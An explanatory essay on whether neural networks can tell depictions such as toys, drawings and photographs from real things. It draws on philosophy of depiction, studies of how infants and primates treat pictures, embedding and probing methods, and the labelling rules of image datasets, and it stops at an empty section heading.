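# Whether neural networks can tell a depiction of a thing from the thing itself

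## What it means to tell a picture, a sign or a simulation from the real thing

A depiction is an object that shows something it is not, such as a photograph, drawing, statue or toy. Adults seldom confuse depictions with the things they show. A neural network is a program that learns by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers on examples. It usually learns about dogs from pictures and sentences rather than from dogs themselves. It is therefore fair to ask whether it can tell a dog from a depiction of one, though the question is harder to state than it looks.

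Photographs of a dog, a toy dog and a card with the word "dog" on it all bring up the same concept, as does a story about a dog. Each shows or describes a dog, but they differ in what is actually there in the photographed scene or the events of the story. The photographs record a living animal, a stuffed object and a piece of card, while the dog in the story may be only the writer's invention. A program that labels all four "dog" has identified what they show or describe, but not what kind of thing is actually there.

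A lookalike is anything that resembles a thing without being that thing. It can be made deliberately, like a toy, or arise by chance, like the face that people see in a wall socket. A sign, in the everyday sense, is a word or symbol that stands for a thing and doesn't have to resemble it.

### How a picture shows what it shows

Philosophers of art have mostly studied what makes a picture a picture of a dog. Their answers also bear on what is really there, because each gives a different account of how the picture differs from the dog.

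The oldest account of how a picture depicts a dog, which goes back to Plato, is that the picture's shapes and colours resemble the dog's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Depiction* (2017) describes the American philosopher Nelson Goodman's 1968 objections to this idea. A dog resembles its portrait exactly as much as the portrait resembles the dog, but the dog is not a picture of the portrait. A copy of the portrait also resembles the portrait more closely than it resembles the dog, yet it still depicts the dog. Defenders reply that they use resemblance to explain what makes a portrait pictorial when a written description of the same dog is not, rather than why a picture represents anything. That seems a fair reply, but it concedes the point that matters here, that similarity alone cannot settle which of two similar things is the dog.

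John Hyman, a present-day defender of the resemblance theory, defines the resemblance precisely using occlusion shape, the flat cross-section of the cone of light that runs from an object to the eye. A round coin seen at an angle, for example, has an elliptical occlusion shape. Hyman's principle is that a patch on a picture's surface has the same shape as the occlusion shape of whatever it depicts, from the picture's point of view. If so, a good picture and its subject can present the same outlines to a single unmoving eye, and the viewer needs something other than outlines to tell them apart. Hyman points to the effect of movement, since walking round a statue brings new sides of its subject into view and walking round a painting does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the most widely accepted reason for rejecting theories of this kind is that they define depiction without mentioning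 the viewer's experience or the culture in which people make pictures.

In *Art and Illusion* (1960), the art historian Ernst Gombrich argued that seeing a picture depends on the viewer, who projects a trial interpretation onto the marks, which seem to change if it fits. His example was the drawing that people can see as a duck or as a rabbit. Textbooks often call this the illusion theory, but Gombrich rejected the label, writing that nobody looking at the duck-rabbit has the illusion of facing a real animal. *Triangulating Depiction* (Marchetti, 2026) treats his view as one of the two main competing theories of what seeing a picture is like. It describes the view as an alternation in which the viewer sees the marked surface, then the scene, then the surface again, though the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that Gombrich never quite says this. The objection is that people looking at a drawing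 of a dog seem to see the dog and the paper together, without switching between them. Alternation may suit the duck and the rabbit because they are rival interpretations of the same lines, which the dog and the paper are not.

Gombrich explained toys differently, as *Meditations on Meyer's Hobby Horses* recounts. A hobby horse is a broomstick with a crude head. In his view, it substitutes for a horse rather than portraying one or signifying the concept, and it is horselike only because a child can ride it. This is a good reason not to treat every lookalike as a kind of picture, since a toy can stand in for something because of what someone can do with it, even if the resemblance is slight.

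In Goodman's own theory, pictures belong to symbol systems, as words do, and a portrait denotes its sitter by convention, just as a name denotes its bearer. Pictorial systems differ from others in their structure. Between any two pictures a third is always possible, whereas numerals are separate characters with gaps between them. Nearly every feature of a picture also affects its meaning, even the thickness of a line, while a printed letter stays the same letter in another typeface. Flint Schier and Richard Wollheim objected that someone who can recognise a picture of a cat, and who knows what dogs look like, will recognise a picture of a dog without further teaching. Knowing that the French word "chat" means a cat doesn't help with "chien". This is a strong objection to treating pictures as a vocabulary, though the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that readers can also work out new cases in guitar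 tablature, which seems clearly conventional.

One part of Goodman's theory still holds. He argued that to say a Rubens painting represents Pegasus is to classify it as a Pegasus-picture, not to relate it to a winged horse, since no winged horse exists. When an image-recognition program labels a photograph of a toy "dog", the label can likewise be read as classifying the image as a dog-picture, not as describing an animal.

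The British philosopher Wollheim developed his theory through his disagreement with Gombrich. He called the experience of looking at a picture seeing-in, and insisted that it is a single experience with two simultaneous aspects. The viewer is visually aware of the marked surface and also discerns something in it, a feature he named twofoldness. Seeing-in also happens with stains on an old wall, where nobody has depicted anything. A picture differs from a stain because someone marked the surface intending others to see, say, a bison in it, and succeeded. A drawn face therefore differs from the face in a wall socket in its history, though the two might look exactly alike.

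Critics object to Wollheim's treatment of trompe l'oeil painting, which aims to fool the eye. Because such painting suppresses awareness of the surface, he had to say that it depicts nothing, which many find hard to believe. Critics also object that he declined to explain how seeing a dog in a surface relates to seeing a dog face to face, calling the two incommensurable. Robert Hopkins later offered an explanation by defining seeing-in as an experience of likeness in outline shape, which appears to be the same property as Hyman's occlusion shape.

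Wollheim's idea of twofoldness comes closest to specifying the ability to tell a depiction from the real thing. A viewer who sees a picture as a picture is aware of both its subject and the object that carries it at the same time. Wollheim was describing conscious experience, but a network would meet the functional part of his idea, whether or not it is conscious, by representing "dog" and "plush toy", or "dog" and "flat print", at once.

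Kendall Walton argues that pictures are props in games of make-believe. Someone who looks at a picture of a dog imagines that their looking at it is seeing a dog. This account is part of a wider theory of artistic representation, which is an advantage when one of the four inputs is a story. However, it does not explain why the particular shapes on the canvas call for imagining a dog and not a cat, a weakness the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also finds in other theories of pictorial experience.

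### Icon, index and symbol

A viewer can know that a picture shows a dog without knowing whether that dog exists. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce addressed this problem in *What Is a Sign?* (1894). He called anything that conveys an idea about a thing to a mind a "sign", and distinguished signs by how they are connected with their objects. An icon imitates its object. An index is physically connected with its object, as a weathercock is with the wind. A symbol is connected with its object through usage, as most words are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce's Theory of Signs* gives the further example of a molehill on a lawn, which is an index of a mole because moles make molehills. It also reports that by 1903 Peirce doubted whether anyone could find a pure icon or a pure index, since a single sign can be iconic, indexical and symbolic at once.

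Photographs are the standard mixed case. They resemble their objects, but Peirce pointed out that they do so because the way they are made physically forces them to correspond to nature point by point. From much the same fact, Walton drew the bolder conclusion that we literally see dead relatives in photographs of them. *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs* explains his reasoning that a photograph depends on the scene in a way that is not mediated by anyone's beliefs about it. If your ancestor had been smiling, the photograph would have come out differently, whatever the photographer thought. One can accept this dependence without accepting Walton's conclusion. A computer-generated image of a dog lacks it, however photographic the image looks.

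Peirce argued that a likeness alone cannot show whether its object exists. A drawing of a wheel, he wrote, leaves the spectator unsure whether it copies something real or is "a mere play of fancy". The same is true of a map with no tie to a known place, such as the map of Brobdingnag in *Gulliver's Travels*. But he allowed an exception for a map with no lettering or grid on which someone has marked a newly found Arctic island. The map still works as an index, showing where the island is, because the viewer recognises the outlines of Iceland and Greenland and knows that nobody is likely to map another place with that shape.

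Peirce's distinction between icons, indexes and symbols sorts the different kinds of input rather well. A photograph of a dog is an icon of a dog, because it resembles one, and an index of that particular dog, because the dog helped cause the image. A photograph of a toy dog is also an icon of a dog, but it is an index of the toy. The word "dog" on a card is a symbol, which has its meaning by convention. A story about a dog consists of symbols and, if it is fiction, is not an index of any particular animal. On this view, telling the real thing from the rest means identifying what the input is an index of, which requires knowing how inputs of that sort are produced.

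### Simulations respond

Simulations complicate the distinction further because they respond to what people do. *Simulation versus Narrative*, by the game scholar Gonzalo Frasca (2003), defines simulating as modelling one system through another that keeps, for somebody, some of the original's behaviour. A photograph of a plane has the plane's shape and colour, but it will not fly or crash however one handles it. In a flight simulator, more power makes the simulated plane go faster. Toys such as the hobby horse count as simulations under this definition. Frasca also noted that a film of a landing and a simulator's output could look exactly the same to an onlooker. The difference appears only when someone tries to control the plane.

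This gives a good test for pictures but a poor one for simulations. A picture doesn't respond as its subject would when someone acts on it, but a simulation does, at least in the respects its makers modelled. An observer can recognise a simulation by behaviour its makers left out, or by outside evidence, such as the fact that a crash in the simulator damages no aircraft. Someone who can only watch the screen may have access to neither.

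Philosophers disagree about whether people experience virtual reality as they do ordinary pictures. Grant Tavinor has argued that headsets give users the same twofold experience, in which they see both the scene and the display surface. *Seeing in VR, without Seeing-In* (2025) argues that this description is wrong. If so, headset users lack the awareness of a surface that keeps gallery visitors from mistaking a picture for what it depicts. In *The artifactual theory of depiction*, Terrone (2025) instead classifies pictures by function, as artefacts whose structure serves to produce a peculiar perceptual experience. Sculpture and virtual reality can then be classed with pictures without assuming that they all work like paintings.

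### The photograph of a depiction

An image model, a neural network that takes images as input, receives a grid of numbers that give the colour of each pixel. The grid has the same format whether the camera pointed at a dog or at a drawing of one. A person in front of a canvas can check whether it is a picture by stepping sideways, looking with both eyes or touching it. Infants at first grasp at pictures, and they can learn something from failing to pick up what they see. A model with one still image can make none of these checks.

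Researchers cannot give a model a real dog and a picture of a dog and ask which is which. They can usually test only whether it distinguishes a photograph of a thing from a photograph of a depiction of it. The philosopher John Kulvicki, whose theory the Stanford Encyclopedia covers, considers it characteristic of pictures that a picture of a picture reproduces the relevant shapes and colours of the original. A sharp photograph of a good print, taken head-on and cropped to the edges, can come out almost identical to the original photograph. No person or model could then tell the two apart from the pixels, so failing the test would prove nothing. A fair test has to leave some clue in the frame, such as a border, a seam on a plush toy, glare on the paper or a thumb at the edge.

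Cartoons differ from photographs in line and texture all over the image, so a network can learn to sort one from the other without learning that a drawn dog isn't a living animal. Success at this task shows only that the network can detect differences in style. Better evidence comes from cases where the style stays constant, such as photographs of a dog and a lifelike toy dog taken with the same camera on the same carpet.

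A sceptic may say that none of this can help a system that receives only images, because it has never encountered a real dog to contrast with depictions of dogs. At most, it could learn that some images go with the word "real" and others with "toy" or "painting", so "real" would just be the name of another style to it.

People shown the photographs of the dog and the toy dog on a phone can say which one shows an animal, although they too have only an image in front of them. Having only an image at the moment of judgement therefore does not rule the ability out. A sceptic can reply that people have spent a lifetime handling both dogs and toys, just as the reader of Peirce's Arctic map already knows about coastlines. That is true, but it shifts the objection to what a system has learned beforehand and from what sources. Many current systems have learned from a great deal of text as well as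 images, including text about what dogs and toys do, and some also control robots. Whether such indirect acquaintance is enough looks like an empirical question, and the answer may well differ from one ability to another.

### Looking inside a network

Much of the evidence comes from a network's internal state, and reading it takes a few technical terms.

An embedding is the list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long, that a network uses to represent an input. One can treat the list as a point in a space with one dimension per number, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. If two inputs count as alike for the task, training tends to place their embeddings close together.

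Cosine similarity measures how nearly two such arrows, *u* and *v*, point the same way. It is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The top line multiplies the lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom line divides out the arrows' lengths. The value is 1 for arrows in the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows in opposite directions.

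A vision-language model is a neural network that processes images and text together. Some can write answers to questions about a picture. Others only score how well a picture and a piece of text match.

CLIP, a scoring model that OpenAI released in 2021, has one network for images and one for text, and both produce embeddings in the same space. OpenAI trained both networks on about 400 million images with their captions, raising the cosine similarity between an image and its own caption and lowering it between mismatched pairs. A user can classify a picture by embedding candidate captions, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a toy dog", and choosing the one whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's.

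A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes an input, without changing the network. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. If it can sort new inputs into, say, real animals and toys, the information is decodable, meaning that it can be read from the activations whether or not the network uses it.

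A made-up example shows why one needs both cosine similarity and probes. Suppose the embedding of a dog photograph is (10, 3, 1) and that of a toy-dog photograph is (10, 3, −1). Their cosine similarity is 108/110, or about 0.98, so by that measure they are nearly identical. Yet a probe that uses only the third number separates them perfectly. A network can therefore give a thing and its depiction very similar embeddings and still encode the difference, which may lie along a single direction in the space. Researchers have looked for a direction in CLIP that runs from real things to lookalikes. Probes can also mislead. If most of the toys in a collection stand on white backgrounds, a probe may learn to detect white backgrounds instead of toys.

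### Three standards

To say that a model "can tell" a depiction from the real thing may mean any of the following.

- The difference is decodable. A probe can read from the model's activations which of the two an input shows, including for inputs that played no part in fitting the probe.
- The model reports the difference. Asked in words, it answers correctly.
- The difference governs what the model does. Keep the subject the same, change only whether it is real, and the model's behaviour changes in a way that suits the task.

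Testing a model by what it says requires careful questions. Adults point at a drawing and say "that's a dog" without mistaking it for a real one, so a model that answers yes to "Is this a dog?" for a photograph of a toy may only be using the word as people do. The question "Could the thing in this photograph be hungry?" is less ambiguous.

Whether a network should act on the difference between a depiction and the real thing depends on its task. A program that searches for pictures of dogs should return drawings too, but a self-driving car that brakes for a pedestrian in an advertisement on the side of a bus has made a mistake. To show that a model's behaviour depends on the difference, researchers have to change the scene or the model's activations and observe the result. Otherwise, they can't rule out that the model is responding to some feature that tends to accompany real things.

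People also meet these standards unevenly. Cinema viewers who duck when a train rushes at the camera could still say, if asked, that the train is only on the screen. A car's software might do the opposite, correctly ignoring the printed pedestrian but having no output in which to state the reason. If a system's behaviour reliably follows the difference, the system must contain information about it, though perhaps in a form that a linear probe would miss. But finding that information in a network doesn't show that its behaviour follows the difference, because the information may never affect an answer or an action.

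## How people and animals learn to treat pictures as pictures

By about seven months, babies can tell a toy from a photograph of it, yet at nine months they still paw at the photograph. Noticing the difference evidently doesn't determine how an infant acts. Babies and baboons can't answer questions, so psychologists have had to study how they treat pictures by observing how they look, reach and search.

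### Hands on the page

The psychologist Judy DeLoache and colleagues (1998), in *Grasping the Nature of Pictures*, reported that nine-month-olds touch the objects in pictures and even try to pick them up off the page. Babies in the United States and the Ivory Coast both did this, so it is probably not specific to an American upbringing. By 19 months, children pointed at the pictured objects instead. The researchers thought that infants are unsure what a picture is and handle it to find out. They did not conclude that the babies mistook pictures for the things themselves.

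Others have doubted that the babies were grasping at all. Ziemer, Plumert and Pick (2012), in *To Grasp or Not to Grasp*, gave nine-month-olds realistic photographs, coloured outlines, abstract blobs and blank pages. The infants mostly rubbed and patted all of them. They grasped more at the photographs than at the rest, but only 24% of the infants grasped only at the photographs.

Touch complicates such experiments, because a baby who pats a photograph feels flat paper and may change what it does next. In *A Picture You Can Handle*, Ziemer and Snyder (2016) placed toys, photographs and a tablet screen under the same clear plastic sheet so that everything felt alike. The 20 infants, aged 7 to 10 months, grasped on 38% of trials with toys, 12% with photographs and 7% with screen images. They patted all three at similar rates (68%, 58% and 60%). The same paper describes earlier work by Yonas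 and colleagues, in which nine-month-olds held their hands higher when reaching for an object than for a photograph of one. Those infants approached the photograph much as they approached an abstract pattern.

Shuwairi (2019), in *Haptic exploration of depicted and real objects by 9-month-old infants*, found that infants grasped only at real objects. But they handled the picture more persistently than the object, and they lifted it and peeked underneath as if searching for the thing it showed. Shuwairi suggests that laboratories may disagree because they score hand movements differently. On balance, the evidence suggests that nine-month-olds don't believe they can pick up a photographed toy, and it fits fairly well with DeLoache's more modest idea that they are investigating the picture.

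Nine-month-old infants can also apply what they learn from a picture to the real object. In *Picturing objects in infancy*, 31 nine-month-olds became familiar with a photograph of an object and then chose between the real object and a new one. When both were visible, they reached more for the new object, which suggests that they recognised the old one and had tired of it. When both were hidden, they reached more for the object from the photograph. *Developmental trajectories of picture-based object representation*, a follow-up with 6- and 11-month-olds, suggests that what infants retain from a picture is weaker than what they retain from an object.

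### The model room

DeLoache's best-known experiment tests whether a child can use a depiction to learn about something else. A toddler watches an experimenter hide a miniature toy dog in a scale model of a room, perhaps behind a tiny chair. The experimenter explains that a bigger dog is hiding in the same place in the full-sized room, and the child goes to look for it. Only the first search counts. The child then returns to the model to find the miniature dog, so the experimenter can check that they remember where it was hidden.

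The Los Angeles Times, in *Game Gives Clues to When Children Achieve Concept* (1988), reported an early version of the experiment with two groups of 16 children and a sudden change between 30 and 36 months. Later experiments support this. DeLoache (2000), in *Dual Representation and Young Children's Use of Scale Models*, reports that three-year-olds typically go straight to the right place in the room on 75–90% of trials, and children six months younger on only 15–20%. The younger children find the miniature dog in the model about 80% of the time, so they remember the hiding place but don't apply what they know about the model to the room.

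DeLoache's explanation is that the task requires dual representation, meaning that the child must think of the model both as an object and as a symbol of the room. (She uses "symbol" for anything someone intends to stand for something else, which is broader than Peirce's use.) Because the model is an attractive toy, children focus on it as an object and miss what it stands for. If so, they should do better when the model is less interesting as an object and worse when it is more interesting. Neither prediction is obvious, since young children usually learn better with solid objects and perform better with familiar materials.

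| What the child experienced | Age | Correct first searches | Standard model task, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenter points to the place in a picture | 2½ | nearly 80% | about 15% |
| Experimenter hides the toy among four loose pieces of model furniture | 2½ | 16% | about 15% |
| Model stands behind a plastic window | 2½ | 54% | 28% |
| Same, with a different room and model | 2½ | 48% | 13% |
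| Child plays with the model for 5–10 minutes first | 3 | 44% | 75% |

The groups were small, with 8 to 12 children in each of the experiments from 2000, and some of the comparison figures come from earlier studies. But the second window experiment included both groups and got the same result. The averages also obscure differences between children. In the first window experiment, seven of the 12 children succeeded on at least three of four trials and four never succeeded, which looks more like grasping an idea or missing it than like gradual improvement.

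In *The Credible Shrinking Room*, DeLoache, Miller and Rosengren (1997) convinced 2½-year-olds that a machine had shrunk the room, so the children took the model to be the room itself. They did much better than children who had to treat the model as a symbol for the room, which shows that they could match the tiny chair to the big one. Sharon and DeLoache (2003), in *The role of perseveration in children's symbolic understanding and skill*, addressed a rival explanation, that toddlers merely go back to wherever they searched before. This habit may contribute to their errors, but it doesn't explain why a sheet of plastic in front of the model helps.

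Practice with an easier task also helps. DeLoache, Simcock and Marzolf (2004), in *Transfer by Very Young Children in the Symbolic Retrieval Task*, describe an earlier study in which 2½-year-olds started with a version where the larger space was not much bigger than the model. The next day they found the toy in the standard task 67% of the time, compared with 35% for children without that experience. In the 2004 experiments, the benefit persisted despite a change of building and a week's delay. Still, children usually can't work out the relation between model and room without an explanation until they are five.

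Children also don't come to understand every kind of depiction at the same time. DeLoache's Scientific American article *Mindful of Symbols* describes toddlers who tried to sit on the tiny chair from the model. It also reports that John Flavell and colleagues found that many children under four think popcorn will fall out of a pictured bowl if someone turns the picture upside down.

### Animals that have never seen a picture

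Many captive animals, unlike nearly all human adults, have never seen a picture. Parron, Call and Fagot (2008), in *Behavioural responses to photographs by pictorially naive baboons*, trained 55 such baboons to take a slice of banana rather than a pebble. They then had the baboons choose between a real slice and a photograph of one, between the banana photograph and a real pebble, and between the banana photograph and a photograph of a pebble. Four gorillas and seven chimpanzees did the same tests.

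The baboons reliably preferred real banana to the photograph, so they could tell the two apart. They also preferred the photograph to either kind of pebble. In the final choice, the only one in which the animals could handle what they picked, 43 of the 46 baboons that took part chose the banana picture, and 17 of those ate at least some of it (Parron, 2018, *Pictorial Competence in Primates*). All four gorillas ate the picture. The five chimpanzees that chose it grasped it, sniffed it or put it to their mouths, but didn't eat it.

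Parron and colleagues concluded that the baboons took the photograph for a real banana, though a poor example of one. That is plausible, but a forced choice exaggerates confusion, because an animal that suspects something is wrong with the banana may still prefer it to a pebble. The baboons also lost interest quickly, and only half were still responding on the fourth test trial.

Parron distinguishes three ways animals respond to pictures. In confusion, the animal responds to the picture as it would to the thing. In independence, it responds to colours and patterns without connecting them to anything depicted. In equivalence, it connects the picture to the thing while knowing that they differ. Independence is easy to mistake for understanding. For example, some capuchin monkeys learned to sort photographs with people in them from photographs without, but the researchers found that the pictures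 of people contained more red pixels, so the monkeys may have been responding to colour rather than recognising people.

The best evidence for equivalence comes from chimpanzees with long training in signs. Two males, Sherman and Austin, learned to label real foods and tools with two lexigrams, abstract shapes on a keyboard. They then labeled pictures of foods and tools correctly, and did not confuse the pictures with the objects. Ai, a chimpanzee in Kyoto with similar training, learned to pick out photographs of flowers and then picked out line drawings of them. Three adults without her training did not, though three juveniles did. Parron takes this as evidence that experience with pictures matters more than species. The untrained chimpanzees that declined to eat the banana picture are evidence against this view, but there were too few of them to settle the question.

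Signs can also make it easier to act sensibly. DeLoache cites experiments by Boysen and colleagues in which a chimpanzee received whichever of two amounts of food it did not choose. The chimpanzees couldn't stop themselves from choosing the larger amount of actual food, but when numerals replaced the food, they readily chose the smaller number and got the larger reward.

### What a flat picture leaves out

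Gerhard, Culham and Schwarzer (2016), in *Distinct Visual Processing of Real Objects and Pictures of Those Objects*, list several ways in which even a perfectly matched photograph differs from a solid object. One is depth from two eyes. Each eye sees a solid object from a slightly different position, and the difference between the two views depends on how far away each part is. For eyes a distance *b* apart, looking at an object whose front is at distance *d* and whose back is a further *t* away, the back shifts relative to the front by an angle of roughly

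*b* × (1/*d* − 1/(*d* + *t*)) radians.

When a toy 5 cm deep is 60 cm away from eyes set 6 cm apart, its back shifts relative to its front by about 0.0077 radians (0.44 degrees) between the two eyes' views, nearly the width of the full moon. In a photograph, this shift almost disappears because the front and back of the toy lie on the same sheet of paper.

A viewer using one eye can get the same information by moving. If the viewer moves 6 cm sideways, the near parts of the toy shift across the far parts by the same 0.44 degrees, while the parts of a photographed toy don't shift relative to one another. Infants use the two-eyed cue early. Ziemer and Snyder describe experiments in which infants of about five months and older saw two flat displays, one drawn to look nearer. With one eye covered, the infants reached for the nearer-looking display, but with both eyes open they did not.

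Real objects also differ from pictures in that people can touch them and act on them. Gerhard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people bid about 50% more for snacks and trinkets in front of them than for the same items in photographs. A transparent barrier removed the premium, although it left the depth cues intact. Fairchild, Holler and colleagues (2024) point out in *Naturalistic Object Representations Depend on Distance and Size Cues* that pictures also give ambiguous information about size and distance, since a small object nearby can fill as much of the image as a large one far away.

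A single still image provides only cues such as shading, perspective, overlap and surface texture, without two-eyed depth, movement or touch. A second camera or a video would restore some depth information, and a robot that can reach for objects would restore touch.

Brain imaging suggests that the cues missing from pictures matter to adults even when they are only looking. In *Bringing the real world into the fMRI scanner*, Snow, Pettypiece and colleagues (2011) used functional MRI, which measures brain activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. The brain's response to an image usually weakens when the image is repeated. Volunteers saw repeated and unrepeated pairs, either as solid objects or as matched photographs. Repetition clearly weakened the response to photographs in many object-processing regions but hardly weakened the response to solid objects, although the overall response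 to the two was similar. Snow and colleagues, quoted in Discover Magazine, call the results preliminary and suggest that depth cues from using both eyes might first alert the brain to a real object.

Gerhard and colleagues repeatedly showed 61 seven-month-olds and 59 nine-month-olds either a toy or a life-sized photograph of it until they lost interest. Both age groups looked longer at the toys at first but tired of them faster than of the photographs, roughly the reverse of what the adult scans would lead us to expect. When the toy and its photograph then appeared side by side, the infants preferred the toy, even if they had just spent several minutes looking at it. This shows they could tell the two apart. The experiment can't show whether the toy's depth or the prospect of grabbing it attracted them, although it was out of reach.

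All these comparisons require a solid object in the room. Gabriel, Simões-Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Visual categorisation of images of familiar objects based on their authenticity*, used only photographs, which is much closer to what an image model works with. Sixteen adults in a scanner saw 300 photographs of fruit, flowers and desserts, half showing real items and half showing fakes, such as plastic or crocheted versions. Each photograph appeared for half a second, and the volunteers pressed a button for "real" or "fake". The researchers evened out the average brightness of the images but deliberately did not match their textures. They expected real things to have more complex textures than synthetic ones, and brain regions sensitive to texture to respond particularly strongly to the difference. A difference in brain activity between real and fake items could therefore reflect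 texture rather than a representation of realness itself, although texture may help people judge what is real.

### Carrying the tests over to machines

Reaching tests suit any system that can act. The plastic sheet is worth copying because it ensures that a system's later movements reflect what it sees rather than what it has just felt. Blank pages and abstract patterns are useful too, because a robot that reaches for every coloured patch is not mistaking pictures for things.

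The search task needs more adjustment, because a program could pass it by matching the miniature chair to the big chair, without any notion that one room stands for the other. Toddlers in the shrinking-room experiment made the same match without treating the model as a symbol. A better test would be to ask the machine how many toys there are. The answer is two, one in each place, if the model stands for the room, but only one if the model is the room after shrinking.

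An animal that applies what it knows about a thing to a picture of it may be mistaking the picture for the thing, or it may understand what the picture depicts. A baboon that mistakes a photograph for a banana will apply what it knows about bananas to the photograph. A chimpanzee that understands pictures will apply some of the same knowledge, such as which label goes with bananas, but it won't expect the photograph to be edible. Distinguishing these two cases takes one task where the picture and the thing call for the same response and another where they don't. For example, an animal that understands pictures should label both the banana and the photograph as food but try to eat only the banana.

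## What training data teaches networks about depictions

Infants investigate pictures with their hands. Most image networks learn instead from a fixed collection of images, each with a label or caption, and training adjusts the network until it predicts that text well. Whether it learns to tell a drawn horse from a living one therefore depends a good deal on whether the text mentions the difference. Suppose a collection contains these three images:

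| Image | Label | Caption |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a horse in a field | horse | a photo of a horse |
| Oil painting of a horse | horse | a painting of a horse |
| Pencil drawing of a horse | horse | a sketch of a horse |

A classifier chooses one label from a fixed list. It gives each label a probability, and its error on an image is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the correct label. The correct label for all three images is "horse", so the network could give them exactly the same embedding and still bring its error arbitrarily close to zero. Distinguishing the photograph from the sketch would therefore not reduce its error. Researchers call this invariance, because the response doesn't vary with the image's style.

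CLIP has to match each image with its own caption. If the three images had the same embedding, they would also have the same cosine similarities to the captions, and the network would have to give the captions the same probabilities, *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, whichever image it was matching. These add up to 1, so the average error,

−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + ln *p*₃) / 3,

could not fall below ln 3, or about 1.10, which is the error from pure guessing. To do better, the network has to embed the photograph, the painting and the sketch differently. Its training favours discrimination between them.

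What a network learns here depends on the text it is trained with, not on the type of network. If all three captions read "a horse", training would not teach CLIP to separate the images, but it would teach a classifier with "sketch of a horse" among its labels to do so. A network that isn't taught to separate them may still retain the difference because nothing in its training removed it.

### A horse in any medium

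Early work on depictions in computer vision aimed for invariance. *The Cross-Depiction Problem* (Cai, Corradi and colleagues, 2015) defined the problem as recognising objects whether they are photographed, painted or drawn. The paper suggested that an image search starting from a photograph of the Queen of England should also find her portrait on postage stamps.

Researchers collected photographs and artworks of 50 kinds of object and trained several recognition methods on 30 images of each kind. One method applied a simple classifier to the activations of a convolutional network, a type of network that scans images for small patterns. After training on photographs, it identified 97% of new photographs but only 73% of artworks. The accuracy of an older method that mostly counts local patterns fell from 84% on photographs to 44% on artworks. Only a method that modelled how an object's parts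 are arranged in space avoided a large drop, falling from 85% to 83%.

To explain the drop, Cai and colleagues reduced the raw pixels of each image to four numbers and compared the averages for different groups of images. In about two-thirds of the comparisons, the averages for photographs and artworks of the same object were further apart than those for two different objects in the same medium. Four numbers are a very crude summary of an image, but the result suggests that the medium is one of the most conspicuous things about a picture and is harder to ignore than to detect.

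In *Detecting People in Artwork with CNNs*, Westlake, Cai and Hall (2016) described the aim as "a dog is a dog", even if someone has drawn it with a stick in the sand. They marked the people in images of 43 styles, including photographs, cartoons and cubist paintings. Their best network reached an average precision of 58%, a measure that combines how many of the people a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. The best earlier system reached 45%. Training the network on more image regions without people improved its results. The researchers had expected this to teach it which features come from a person and which from a style of painting.

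That is a sensible way to find people in paintings, but a detector that did this perfectly would draw the same box around a painted person as around a living one.

### What labellers count as a horse

The standard version of ImageNet, the best-known collection of labelled images, has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. Its makers told the people gathering images to choose "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc.", an instruction that *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) attributes to Deng (2012). A classifier trained on ImageNet therefore has little chance to learn about drawings.

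Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, quote the same instruction and add, "We do the opposite." Their test set, ImageNet-R (for "renditions"), has 30,000 images from 200 of ImageNet's classes. They found the images with search terms such as "cartoon", "origami", "sculpture", "toy" and "plush object". A standard classifier, ResNet-50, misclassified 7.9% of ordinary ImageNet photographs from these classes and 63.9% of the renditions.

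The correct answer for a plush animal in ImageNet-R is the name of the animal. A low score shows that a network fails to recognise what the toy represents. A high score could come from a network that recognises toys as toys or from one that takes them for animals, so the test cannot distinguish what Parron calls equivalence from what she calls confusion. The methods that improved the score also pushed networks towards invariance. For example, repainting the training photographs in the styles of artworks while keeping their labels reduced the error to 58.5%, and combining two other kinds of distortion reduced it to 53.2%.

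Other labelling instructions draw the line in different places:

- In *Do We Need More Training Data?* (2015), labellers looking for horses accepted some pictures of horses but rejected images in which all the horses were toys or photoshopped.
- CAM2, a Purdue University project, tells labellers to mark objects in posters and signs if they are photorealistic, but not if they are cartoons or symbols.
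- For a collection of birds and bicycles, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) asked whether an image contained a bird "or a depiction of a bird", such as a toy or painting. The researchers kept only images in which the main object was not a depiction.
- *ImageNet-D* (2024), a test set of computer-generated images, asked labellers whether they could recognise the object and also whether someone could use it as the named object.

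CAM2's rule would count a pedestrian pictured in a bus advertisement as a person, which is the wrong label for training a self-driving car. *ImageNet-D*'s question about use is closer to Gombrich's view of the hobby horse, although the "objects" in its images are computer-generated.

Open Images, a Google collection of 9.2 million photographs from Flickr, distinguishes depictions from real objects in its labels. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues, 2018) explains that labellers drew boxes around objects of 600 classes and marked an object as a "depiction" if it was, for example, a cartoon, drawing or statue. The definition in Open Images' *Subset with Bounding Boxes (600 classes)* adds that such an object is "not a real physical instance". Neither definition mentions toys. Labellers marked 5.45% of the 14.6 million boxes in the training set, or roughly 800,000, as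 depictions.

Objects with the depiction mark keep their ordinary class label. Kuznetsova and colleagues show, as one example, a pair of busts that they describe as depictions of people. A detector trained only on the class names will learn that a bust is a person. Training it to predict the depiction mark as well forces it to learn what separates busts from people, or at least some clue that usually does.

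Developers can use the same images for both purposes. *Vision-Flan* (2024), a collection of tasks for training vision-language models, reuses images from ImageNet-R, but the task is to identify the kind of rendition, with "toy", "sculpture" and "origami" among the options. Another task is to identify both the medium and the main object, with answers such as "This is a clip art of an apple." A correct answer covers both parts of Wollheim's twofoldness, at least for flat pictures.

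### Sorting the web's images

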